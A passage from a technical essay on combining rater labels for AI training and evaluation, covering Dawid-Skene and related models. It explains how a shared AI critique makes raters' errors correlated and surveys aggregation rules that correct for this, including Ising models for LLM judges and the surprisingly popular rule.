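P(rater prefers a) = η × P(a beats b) + (1 − η) × P(b beats a).

If the scores imply that a beats b 73% of the time, a rater with η = 0.9 will choose a about 68% of the time. A rater with η = 0.5 chooses at random, so their labels don't affect the scores, and a rater with η near 0 reports everything backwards. Crowd-BT works well when raters compare each output with several others, because those comparisons determine the output's score. In RLHF, most outputs appear in only one or a few comparisons, so a reward model can supply the scores instead, and methods such as RE-PO estimate reliability while training that model.

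### What the ratings have to contain

Two raters aren't enough to estimate how accurate each one is without known answers. Suppose each rater is equally accurate on flawed and sound outputs, and the two kinds are equally common. The ratings then show only how often the two raters agree. If they agree on 58% of items, both might be right 70% of the time, like the unassisted example panel, or one might be right 90% of the time and the other 60%.

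A third rater settles the matter. Let c₁₂ be the share of items on which raters 1 and 2 agree minus the share on which they disagree. For independent raters with accuracies p₁ and p₂, c₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1), and therefore

(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃.

In the first example, the raters' accuracies were 90%, 60% and 60%. The first rater would agree with each of the others on 58% of items, and the other two would agree with each other on 52%. The values of c are then 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which gives the first rater's accuracy, p₁ = 90%, without using any known answers.

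The full Dawid-Skene model also needs three raters. With two labels, three raters can produce eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns, two for each rater plus the class prior. Two raters would give only three numbers for five unknowns. Ibrahim and colleagues report that, in general, three raters are enough if they judge enough of the same items and each rater's answers depend on the truth, since random answers give no information about the other raters.

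Reliable estimates can require many shared items. With 1,000 shared items, the standard error of an agreement rate near 52% is 1.6 points, so the two weaker raters in the example would be hard to distinguish from people guessing. The estimate for the first rater divides by the weaker raters' c of 0.04, so a small error in that c changes the estimate drastically. Estimates are much steadier when most raters are clearly better than chance.

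The formula also has a second solution, in which the accuracies are 10%, 40% and 40% and every label is reversed. Both solutions fit the ratings equally well. Developers normally choose between them by assuming that most raters are right more often than not, and starting the algorithm from the majority vote applies this assumption. They could test it with a few gold items. The starting point also matters because expectation-maximisation can converge on a solution that is better than nearby solutions but not the best overall.

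Some users of Dawid-Skene ignore these conditions. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran, 2026) used it to merge labels from just two AI models on about 35,000 code comments. Without strong extra assumptions, you can't tell from two sets of labels which AI model is more reliable, so when the two disagreed, the result must have depended partly on the starting values or the class prior.

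The remaining requirement is conditional independence. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that Dawid-Skene, GLAD and MACE all assume it, and that correlated errors can change which label is the best choice. Raters who have read the same critique violate this condition, and the models can then count agreement that comes from copying as evidence of skill.

### When the models beat a majority vote

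*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) compared the methods on twelve simulated raters. Five were experts who were right 85% to 97% of the time, five were mediocre (58% to 72%), and two were adversarial (35% to 50%). They judged 1,500 items with two equally common labels, and each result is an average over 60 runs. In one variation, mediocre raters replaced the adversarial ones. In another, all raters missed positive items more often than they raised false alarms.

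| Simulated raters | Majority vote, 3 ratings per item | Dawid-Skene, 3 ratings | Majority vote, 7 ratings | Dawid-Skene, 7 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two adversarial raters | 0.812 | 0.882 | 0.910 | 0.970 |
| No adversarial raters | 0.854 | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.972 |
| Two adversarial raters, more misses than false alarms | 0.794 | 0.881 | 0.868 | 0.975 |

At three ratings per item, Dawid-Skene gained seven points over majority vote with adversarial raters and just over three without them. With three ratings it was slightly more accurate than a majority vote of five (0.873), so using the model could make two fifths of the ratings unnecessary. The gain was largest when raters mostly missed positives, because a vote count can't correct for errors in one direction. The better labels also improved a character-based classifier, which scored 0.973 when trained on them, compared with 0.956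 on majority labels and 0.997 on true labels. A simpler, word-based classifier scored 0.952 with either Dawid-Skene or majority labels.

Beskorovainyi also tested a weighting rule from a working price-statistics system. Every rater started with a weight of 1, which rose by 0.1 when they agreed with the weighted consensus and fell by 0.1 when they disagreed, up to a maximum of 2. At three ratings per item, this rule did no better than a majority vote. Anyone who agreed with the consensus more than half the time gradually rose to the maximum, so experts and mediocre raters ended with the same weight. Even the adversarial raters ended at about 1.9, probably because each rater's vote made up a third of the consensus used to judge it. Log-odds weights avoid this problem because they depend on how often a rater is right.

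The simulation suits Dawid-Skene unusually well because the raters erred independently, all items were equally hard, and each rater judged about 375 items even at three ratings per item. Wullschleger and colleagues compared the methods on real ratings with separately confirmed answers. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for five of their six datasets, ordered by how much rater accuracy varied.

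| Dataset | Ratings per item | Standard deviation of rater accuracy | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genres | 4.2 | 24 points | 69.4 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| Film reviews | 5.6 | 17 points | 88.9 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| Similar-looking animals | 5.0 | 15 points | 81.2 | 84.3 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| Whether one text implies another | 10.0 | 12 points | 91.7 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 92.2 |
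| Everyday objects | 3.0 | 6 points | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.1 |

The gains were largest where raters differed most and disappeared where they were about equally good. Dawid-Skene did best on the animals, where people tended to confuse particular pairs of species. On the everyday objects, it did slightly worse than a majority vote, perhaps because it had to estimate 90 numbers for each rater from about 200 labels. On the sixth dataset, which had 51 ratings per image, all four methods scored about 99.

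Older results also favour modelling the raters, although the choice of method matters. On three datasets that Ibrahim and colleagues tabulate, Dawid-Skene reduced the error rate from 34.9% to 30.0%, from 21.3% to 12.0% and from 10.3% to 7.3%. But on the last dataset, two methods based on simpler rater models had error rates of 40% and 49%, so a developer should test any method on some gold items before relying on it. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which a majority vote did better than Dawid-Skene and GLAD when there were 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators. Most preference datasets have far fewer ratings per item, so modelling the raters could help more.

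The probabilities these models produce are less trustworthy than the labels. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) measured the average gap between a method's confidence and how often it was right across 39 datasets of human ratings. The gap was 12.0 points for a majority vote, whose vote shares were underconfident, and 13.6 points for Dawid-Skene, which was overconfident. They prove that a model like Dawid-Skene would be perfectly calibrated if its assumptions about raters were true, so the overconfidence suggests that real raters don't fit those assumptions. Rescaling the probabilities using some labelled items reduced the gap to 5.9 points for Dawid-Skene but only to 10.6 for the majority vote. Developers who want to use the probabilities in training will therefore still need some known answers.

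### Preferences and the single true label

Dawid-Skene and its extensions assume that each item has one true label. For a preference between two answers, this means that one answer is better and everyone who chose the other made a mistake. A rater's estimated accuracy then measures how often they side with the consensus. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that this could unfairly lower the ability scores of people with valid minority views.

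For example, three raters might prefer concise answers and two might prefer detailed ones, with all five following their own taste 90% of the time. The two tastes favor the same answer on 80% of pairs and conflict on the other 20%. If the consensus follows the larger group's taste, the three raters in that group appear to be right about 90% of the time. The other two appear to be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of the time, although they were just as careful.

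When the tastes conflict on a pair and everyone votes by taste, the concise answer gets 60% of the votes. The log-odds weights are 2.20 for each member of the larger group and 1.05 for each of the other two, so the concise answer wins by 6.59 to 2.09, and the estimated probability that it is "truly" better is 98.9%. A reward model fitted to the votes would learn a score gap of 0.4, compared with 4.5 for one fitted to the estimated probability. If the tastes conflicted on more than half of the pairs, the smaller group would appear to do worse than chance. Its members' weights would turn negative, and each of their votes for a detailed answer would count as evidence for the concise one.

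GLAD reduces the damage because it can treat a contested pair as a hard item and leave its probability closer to 50%. It still treats the disagreement as noise, so the reward model would not learn that two groups want different things. Crowd-BT has the same problem as Dawid-Skene, since it gives a rater with unusual tastes a low η.

A very low reliability estimate is a reason to look at the rater's work before reducing their weight. The rater may have reversed the scale or misread the instructions, which the developer can correct, or may simply have different values from other raters. Developers can also estimate how careful a rater is from factual items or repeated questions and weight their preferences accordingly. This assumes raters are about as careful with matters of taste as with matters of fact, but it doesn't penalise them for unusual tastes.

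## Why standard aggregation becomes overconfident when raters see the same critique

Majority votes, log-odds weights and the Dawid-Skene model all treat each vote as separate evidence, but raters who have read the same critique partly repeat it. The example panel is simple enough to show how this repetition makes the aggregate overconfident.

### Five raters and one critique

Once we know whether the critic is right, the panel's raters err independently, so the committee formula still works within each case:

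- critic right (80% of items): each rater is right 85% of the time, and the majority 97.3%
- critic wrong (20% of items): each rater is right 35% of the time, and the majority 23.5%

Overall, the majority is right on 0.8 × 0.973 + 0.2 × 0.235 = 82.6% of items. Five unassisted raters reach 83.7%, so the critic lowers the majority's accuracy by about one point even though it raises each rater's accuracy by five. The formula for independent raters predicted 89.6%. The loss comes from the items with a wrong critique, where most raters are wrong and the majority is therefore right less often than a single rater.

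The error in the committee's confidence is larger. If raters were independent and each right 75% of the time, each vote in the majority's lead would multiply the odds that it is right by 3. The odds for a unanimous vote of five would be 3⁵ = 243 to 1, or 99.6% confidence. On the actual panel, all five raters are right on 35.6% of items and all five are wrong on 2.3%, so a unanimous answer is right 93.9% of the time, which is odds of about 15 to 1.

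| Vote | Share of items | Share if raters were independent | Confidence assuming independence | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 37.9% | 23.8% | 99.6% | 93.9% |
| 4 to 1 | 38.7% | 41.0% | 96.4% | 83.4% |
| 3 to 2 | 23.4% | 35.2% | 75.0% | 62.8% |

When raters see the same critique, they vote unanimously more often than independent raters would, and their unanimous votes are less reliable. The panel is unanimously wrong about 24 times as often as independent raters would be, and a developer who sends only split votes to an expert will never recheck those items. The side with more votes is still more likely to be right in every row, so with five interchangeable raters, the majority vote gives the best available label. But standard aggregation overstates the confidence in that label, because each vote of lead multiplies the odds that it is correct by only about 1.7.

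### Adding more raters

A developer might hope to make up the loss by hiring more people. The table shows how often the majority would be right.

| Raters | Unassisted | Assisted | Assisted, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 84.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 82.6% | 89.6% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 83.0% | 92.9% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 81.2% | 99.7% |
| Very many | near 100% | near 80% | near 100% |

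Assistance makes a committee of three raters more accurate but reduces accuracy for committees of five or more. Beyond seven, each additional pair of raters slightly lowers the assisted committee's accuracy, because a larger committee is more likely to follow the critic when the critic is wrong. In the limit, the assisted majority always agrees with the critic.

Courts have a similar problem, since every juror hears the same witnesses. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as a jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that for any shared cause, with very many voters, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that the cause pushes individual accuracy below one half. On the example panel, that probability is the critic's error rate,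 20%.

The large committee is still right more often than a single assisted rater, 80% of the time compared with 75%. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) shows that a large committee always does better than a single voter when voters are better than chance on average and their accuracy across questions follows a smooth curve called a beta distribution. This need not hold when the critique is simply right or wrong. With the weaker critic, which is right 60% of the time, a single assisted rater is right 65% of the time, but a very large committee is right only 60% of the time.

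### The effective number of raters

A common summary of shared errors is the effective number of raters, the number of independent raters who would carry as much information as the actual ones. For n raters it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two raters' correctness, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The formula comes from the variance of the share of raters who are right. As *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out, correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, and dividing n by the same factor gives the size of an independent group with equal variance.

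Two assisted raters on the example panel are both right on 0.8 × 0.85² + 0.2 × 0.35² = 60.25% of items, compared with 0.75² = 56.25% if their errors were independent. Dividing the difference of 0.04 by the variance, 0.75 × 0.25, gives an error correlation of ρ = 0.213. Five raters are therefore equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.213) = 2.7 independent ones, and adding more raters can never raise this number above 1/ρ = 4.7.

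The approximation works well for five raters. Three independent raters with 75% accuracy would be right 84.4% of the time, close to the panel's actual 82.6%. The approximation fails for a very large committee, which is right only 80% of the time, while 4.7 independent raters would be right about 89% of the time. The effective number of independent raters keeps rising as raters join, even after accuracy has started to fall.

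The effective-number formula can also be too pessimistic. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on easy items and 60% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Their average accuracy is 75%, ρ is 0.12, and the effective number of raters never exceeds 8.3, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 94%. But since these raters are better than chance even on hard items, a majority vote among enough of them would almost always be right. The formula misses this because it uses the average correlation, while the accuracy of a large committee depends on whether any shared cause pushes raters' accuracy below 50%.

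*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a small example in which correlation makes the majority more accurate. All three advisers are right on 50% of questions, exactly two are right on 30%, and none is right on the remaining 20%. Each adviser is right 70% of the time and their correlation is 0.52, so the effective number of advisers is only 1.5. Yet the majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.4% for three independent advisers of the same accuracy. The majority does better because these advisers usually fail together, so fewer correct votes are outvoted.

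The effective number is still a useful warning for real groups. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine AI models from seven companies to judge how pairs of sentences relate, using three datasets with labels from 100 people per item. On the main dataset, the average correlation was 0.39, and the nine models were worth 2.2 independent ones. Their majority matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, whereas independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but independent models would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

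None of these models saw another's answer, so their shared training was enough to make them err in the same way. People also shared errors, but fewer. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. These figures are harder to interpret because people disagreed, and a model that sided with a reasonable minority was counted as wrong.

### What Dawid-Skene learns from copied votes

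On the example panel, the Dawid-Skene model overestimates how reliable assisted raters are. It fits the hidden label that best explains why raters agree, and the critic's verdict explains this better than the truth does. Raters agree with the verdict on 81% of items (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.65) and with the truth on only 75%.

With a large committee, the estimated labels become the critic's verdicts, and each rater's estimated accuracy becomes 81%. With five raters, that accuracy estimate is about 82%. Because the five are equally accurate, the estimated labels are the same as a majority vote's. They match the critic on 93% of items and the truth on 82.6%. Collecting more items only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

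The consequences are worse when some raters copy more than others. Suppose two more people joined a large committee, one who always copied the critic and one who always ignored it. The model would estimate the copier's accuracy at 100% when it is actually 80%, and the independent rater's at 62% when it is actually 70%. The copier's log-odds weight would then be large enough to overrule everyone else.

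Consider a committee of five in which two raters always copy the critic and three always ignore it. A majority vote is right in two situations:

- the critic is right, and so is at least one independent rater: 0.8 × (1 − 0.3³) = 0.778
- the critic is wrong, and all three independent raters are right: 0.2 × 0.7³ = 0.069

Majority vote is right on 84.7% of items. Given enough items, Dawid-Skene would estimate that the two raters who always agree with each other are never wrong, so it would use their answer every time and be right on 80%. Majority vote does better here because it doesn't give raters extra weight for agreeing with each other.

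Results on real data are less extreme. On Kohli's main dataset, Dawid-Skene was right on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote. On a dataset about choosing the likelier explanation of a story, Dawid-Skene did slightly better than the majority vote, with 89.5% to 88.7%. Weighting the models by their accuracy on items with known answers improved the main result by only 0.2 points. Those weights correct for differences in individual skill, but the models' main problem was that they made the same mistakes.

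### A model in which votes depend on each other

A statistical model can also represent the dependence directly. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model from physics, where it describes magnets whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. Let J_j be 1 if judge j votes "flawed" and 0 if the vote is "sound". For outputs whose true label is y, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

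exp( sum over judges of h_j(y) × J_j + sum over pairs of W_jk(y) × J_j × J_k ).

The number h_j(y) is judge j's own tendency to vote "flawed" on outputs of that kind. If the coupling W_jk(y) between judges j and k is positive, they vote "flawed" together more often than their separate tendencies would imply. If it is zero for every pair, the judges are conditionally independent.

Comparing this probability for flawed and sound outputs gives the best rule:

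log-odds of "flawed" = constant + sum over judges of Δh_j × J_j + sum over pairs of ΔW_jk × J_j × J_k,

where Δ means the value for flawed outputs minus the value for sound ones. If the couplings are the same for both labels, every ΔW is zero and the best rule is still a weighted vote. The weights are no longer the log-odds of each judge's accuracy, however, because part of that accuracy comes from links with other judges. The five-rater example panel is close to this case, with a factor of 1.7 per vote where independence would give 3.

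If the couplings differ between the labels, the best rule must also take pairs of votes into account. For example, a critic might catch every real flaw but sometimes report one that isn't there. Raters would then all call a sound output flawed whenever the critic gave a false alarm, while their votes on flawed outputs would be unrelated. Two "flawed" votes should therefore count for less than twice as much as one.

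### Why more judges may not help

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that an aggregation rule assuming independence can keep making mistakes no matter how many judges vote. In one theorem, most judges vote "sound" on sound outputs, while a steady minority votes "flawed". On flawed outputs, a much larger majority agrees, usually on "flawed" but occasionally on "sound". Every judge is right more than half the time on both kinds of output.

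When nearly all the judges are wrong, the rule that assumes independence treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence. If half the outputs are flawed and nearly all the judges are wrong on a fifth of the flawed outputs, this rule's error rate approaches 10%. The best rule's error rate approaches zero because it accounts for the fact that such strong agreement, in either direction, occurs only on flawed outputs.

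Another theorem covers a setting closer to a shared critique. Each item has a hidden factor that makes all the judges more or less accurate together. The rule that assumes independence again remains worse than the best rule if the two choose different labels on some share of items. The two rules agree when the factor follows a bell curve, the labels are equally common, and errors are symmetric, because both then follow the majority.

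The example panel has such a gap. With a very large committee, about 85% of raters call an output flawed when the critic correctly calls it flawed, and about 65% do when the critic wrongly calls it flawed. A 65% majority for "flawed" is therefore a sign that the output is sound. The effect appears even with 25 raters, where a 15 to 10 vote for "flawed" means a 92% chance that the output is sound. A rule that used this pattern would approach 100% accuracy as the committee grew, whereas majority vote would approach 80%. Pairs of votes aren't enough to detect the pattern, because the panel's critic errs equally often on both labels and the pair terms cancel. Real raters would rarely copy the critic at such a steady rate, so their vote shares would overlap much more.

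The paper also gives a three-judge example in which the independence-based rule assigns one label a probability of 96.8% when the true probability is 3.8%. The example is extreme because two of the judges are wrong more than 80% of the time, and this combination of votes occurs on about one item in 400.

### Tests on AI judges

The experiments are better evidence of a practical benefit. Balasubramanian and colleagues had six AI models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, decide whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was factually correct. They fitted each weighted method to between 1,000 and 3,000 items without using the correct answers. The table shows average accuracy over 20 trials.

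| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising model, same couplings for both labels | Ising model, different couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Allowing for dependence improved on the weighted vote by 7 or 8 points on every task, and most of the gain on relevance and toxicity came from the simpler Ising model. The researchers tuned the methods' settings by hand for the best performance, which may have favoured the models with more settings.

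All the judges were AI models, so we can only infer that these results apply to people who have read a critique. The mechanism is similar, since in both cases something the judges share makes them err on the same items, but the benefit could be much larger or smaller. The six models also judged the same items, which made it possible to estimate a coupling for all 15 pairs. In a large pool of paid raters, most pairs share too few items for that.

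### Evidence that people do not always absorb AI errors

Correlated AI errors do harm only if people adopt them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Three AI models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 questions with known outcomes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

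Spiro then compared the human crowd's forecasts before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, using 179 questions that were open at the time. The crowd had moved towards the AI models' answers, but also towards the truth. After accounting for the truth, it had moved only 2.3% of the way towards the models, which was not significantly different from zero (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 7.3%). Copying on the scale of the example panel is therefore very unlikely on these questions.

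This is weak evidence about assisted rating. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found, and the second forecast could date from as early as February 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long. The AI forecasts came from later models that nobody could have consulted then. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, and the site combines their answers with a median, which a few people copying a model would hardly move. Unlike these forecasters, assisted raters have a critique on screen for every item.

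The lung-scan experiments by He and colleagues are more relevant, because the trainees saw the AI's output as they worked. A majority vote of three trainees was right on 70.5% of scans without AI and 82.6% with it, a larger gain than individual trainees made. Real unassisted raters share errors, unlike those in the example panel, so even a very large committee of them wouldn't approach 100% accuracy. The example therefore exaggerates what a developer loses by showing everyone the same critique.

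### When more advisers help

Sasahara and colleagues ask what a person sees when consulting several AI advisers. Adding independent advisers who are better than chance makes the majority more reliable but also makes disagreement more common. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right on more than 99.999% of questions, but at least two advisers disagree with the rest on about 61%.

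When individual accuracy is below 80%, a visible split, meaning at least two votes on each side, eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority as advisers are added. For advisers who are right 70% of the time, this first happens with 14 advisers, when the majority is right 93.8% of the time and the vote is split 95.3% of the time. At 80% accuracy or above, it never happens. A split vote is therefore normal in a healthy committee, and adding advisers doesn't stop helping at the 80% threshold.

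However, average accuracy can mislead. Advisers who are right 51% of the time on half the questions and 89% of the time on the rest also average 70%, but a majority vote of 14 of them is right only 76.5% of the time.

Too little disagreement can indicate shared errors. Sasahara and colleagues simulated 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. When the correlation between the advisers' hidden scores rose from zero to a moderate 0.2, visible splits fell from 95% to 82.5% of questions, and unanimous mistakes rose from one in 20 million to about one in 2,000. The assisted example panel shows the same pattern, splitting 3 to 2 on 23.4% of items, compared with 35.2% for independent raters. Differences in item difficulty or rater skill can also reduce splits, so a developer needs to account for those before attributing the reduction to the critique.

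### When a majority vote is good enough

Majority voting remains sound if raters are right more than half the time even when the critique is wrong. On the example panel, raters who copy the critique with probability c are right on (1 − c) × 70% of the items where it is wrong, which is above 50% when c is below 2/7 (about 29%). If they copied a quarter of the time, the majority of five would be right 84.6% of the time, better than without the critic, and adding raters would keep improving accuracy. The confidence would still be slightly too high, at 99.2% for a unanimous vote that is right 97.8% of the time.

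An average q0 above 50% is encouraging but doesn't make a majority vote reliable, because some critiques are more persuasive than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes become independent only after accounting for everything that influences them all, and that some of those influences will mislead most people. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, q0 was above 50% when raters saw only evidence, but not when they also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts. A majority vote is therefore much safer when raters see only evidence, though a few misleading quotations could still lead most of them to the wrong answer.

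Even if q0 is below 50%, a majority vote can still be useful when the committee is small and the developer needs only a label. Three assisted raters on the example panel do better than three unassisted ones, and giving each rater one vote avoids rewarding those who copy most. But the developer should compare the committee with the critic on items with known answers. The panel's five raters improve on the critic by 2.6 points. He and colleagues' committees, which had AI help only on the test scans, were slightly less accurate than the AI alone (83.3%).

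## Aggregation rules that account for a shared critique

A majority vote gives equal weight to raters who agree with a critique and raters who reject it. Rejection is usually stronger evidence, because it requires judging the output, while a rater can agree by copying the critique. The aggregation rule can account for this difference if the developer knows which critique each rater read. Other corrections work without this information but require extra questions, scores or judgments.

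### Conditioning on the critique

The developer stores each label with the critique the rater saw, the critic's verdict and version, and the format on screen. The format matters because raters in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues agreed unanimously most often when the form already highlighted the suggested labels. The developer then uses known-answer items to measure how often the critic is right (80% on the example panel), how often raters side with it when it is right (85%), and how often they side with it when it is wrong (65%).

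For a new item, Bayes' rule combines the three numbers with the votes:

log-odds that the critic is right = log(0.80/0.20) + (raters who side with it) × log(0.85/0.65) − (raters who reject it) × log(0.35/0.15)

= 1.39 + 0.27 × (raters who side with it) − 0.85 × (raters who reject it).

A rejection therefore counts about three times as much as an agreement. Suppose 9 of 15 raters side with the critic. The log-odds that the critic is right are 1.39 + 2.41 − 5.08 = −1.28, which is a probability of only 22%, even though a majority vote would follow the critic. If 11 of the 15 side with the critic, the probability is 72%. With many raters, the critic's track record hardly matters, and about 76% of them must side with the critic before the developer should believe it.

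| Raters on the example panel | Majority vote | Conditioned on the critique |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| 15 | 82.2% | 88.0% |
| 25 | 81.2% | 91.8% |

With five raters, both rules choose the same labels, but conditioning gives more accurate confidence estimates. The critic is right 94% of the time when all five raters agree with it and 62% of the time when three do, so the developer can tell which items need an expert.

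The rule can also use separate rates for each rater. A rater who always copies gets a weight of zero, because their agreement is equally likely whether the critic is right or wrong. In the earlier committee of two copiers and three independent raters, this weighting does as well as a majority vote, whereas Dawid-Skene follows the copiers. Real raters differ in this way. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who were more sceptical of AI also rejected more of the correct figures.

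How often raters side with a wrong critique is the hardest number to obtain, and planting wrong critiques helps the developer estimate it. If the developer knows this rate only to within 15 percentage points, the share of raters who must side with the critic could be from 69% to 83%. Knowing the rate to within 5 points narrows that range to between 74% and 78%.

These rates vary so much between tasks that a developer can't rely on figures measured elsewhere. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When AI advice contradicted a person's own judgment, people adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. If the example panel's raters behaved like this, they would be right on 56% of the items where the critic is wrong. A majority vote would then work well,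 and only 63% of a large panel would need to side with the critic. Even so, in all ten datasets the hybrid confirmation tree, which hides the AI's answer from the raters, produced more accurate answers than people who had seen it.

Conditioning fails when some wrong critiques are much more persuasive than others. Suppose the panel's raters copy half of the wrong critiques 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. On average, 65% of raters still side with a wrong critique, so an audit would show no change. But 86% side with a persuasive wrong critique and 85% with a correct one. Adding raters can't distinguish the two, so accuracy can't exceed 90%.

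A developer without known answers could try fitting the Dawid-Skene model separately to the items the critic marked as flawed and those it marked as sound. Within each group, the panel's raters err independently given the true label, so three ratings per item are enough in principle. But on real data, the model might separate easy items from hard ones instead of correct critiques from wrong ones.

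### Asking raters to predict each other

Raters can supply information about what they share. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) ask each person for an estimate and a prediction of the others' average estimate. They then use the predictions to adjust the average estimate, a step called pivoting.

For example, suppose raters score an answer's accuracy out of 100. The critique suggests a score of 60, but the correct score is 80, and that is also what raters find on average when they read the answer. If they give the critique and their own reading equal weight, their average score is 70. To predict the others' scores, a typical rater has to guess what the others found. With a reading of 80 and a critique that suggests 60, their best guess is 70, so they predict an average score of 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 70 = 65. The predictions are closer to the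 critique than the scores are, so the gap between the two shows which way to correct:

pivoted estimate = average score + k × (average score − average prediction).

With k = 1, which Palley and Soll call the minimal pivot, the result is 70 + 5 = 75. With k = 2, it is 80, the correct score. The best k depends on how many raters have information of their own and how much weight they give it, and the developer rarely knows either. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proves that 2 is the largest k whose expected squared error in a large crowd is never higher than that of the simple average, whatever the crowd's make-up.

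Rilling compared the methods on data from twelve experiments with people. With k = 2, pivoting was more accurate than the simple average in all twelve, and the difference was statistically significant in ten. In the experiments that most resemble a shared critique, people estimated how often a biased coin lands heads. Everybody saw the same sequence of tosses, and some also saw extra tosses of their own. Pivoting reduced the typical error from 12.8 to 9.4 percentage points. When the better-informed people had all seen the same extra tosses, the error fell only from 9.3 to 8.5, which was not statistically significant. Raters who all check a critique against the same web page would be like these better-informed people.

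If everyone copies the critique, scores and predictions are equal and the correction is zero. Palley and Soll also found in their coin experiments that the minimal pivot helped less when the true value was near either end of the scale. Pivoting therefore suits graded scores better than judgments of items that are almost certainly flawed or sound.

For votes, *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. It gives the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know Philadelphia is a large historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. "Yes" therefore receives fewer votes than predicted, so the surprisingly popular answer is "no", which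 is correct.

In an example with a very large panel, 65% of raters side with the critic when it is wrong. If the raters knew the panel's error rates and reasoned correctly from their own votes, they would predict about 80% support on average. Actual support is lower than predicted, so the rule rejects the critique. When the critic is right, 85% side with it, which is above the average prediction of about 81%, so the rule accepts the critique.

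With five raters, the same rule performs badly. It accepts the critique only when more than 81% of raters support it, so it rejects the critique after every 4-to-1 vote in the critic's favour, even though the critic is right in 83% of those cases. Its accuracy is 53%, compared with 82.6% for a majority vote. With 25 raters it is still less accurate than a majority vote (74% versus 81%), and it reaches roughly 90% only with about 100 raters. Prelec and colleagues found good results for smaller groups in simulations with randomly chosen voting rates. The panel is a harder case because its two rates, 65% and 85%, are close together.

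In tests by Prelec and colleagues on 490 questions, this rule produced 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge. Art prices provide the closest parallel to a misleading critique. Individual art professionals recognised a $100,000 artwork as worth more than $30,000 about 30% of the time, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. All the professionals knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The rule corrected for this by accepting the higher price range with about 25% of the votes instead of 50%.

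The surprisingly popular rule seems less useful for AI judges. *Beyond Majority Voting* predicts each model's answer from the other models' answers, so predictions don't have to be collected separately. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the correct answer's expected lead is no larger under this rule than under a majority vote. Its explanation is that capable models have fewer of the systematic biases that the rule exploits in people.

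### Separating quality from shared bias

Some methods look for shared influences in the scores themselves. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) start with a matrix of scores that has a row for each item and a column for each judge. They assume that a few hidden factors explain most of what the judges have in common. One factor is the quality of the output. The others are confounders, such as length or style, that also affect many judges' scores.

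For numerical scores, the method has four steps:

1. Calculate the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix. An entry is close to zero if two judges' scores are unrelated once the other judges' scores are known.
2. Split this matrix into a sparse part, which contains direct links between particular pairs of judges, and a low-rank part, which contains the effects of the hidden factors.
3. Find the main patterns in the low-rank part. Each pattern gives every judge a loading, which measures how strongly the factor moves that judge's scores.
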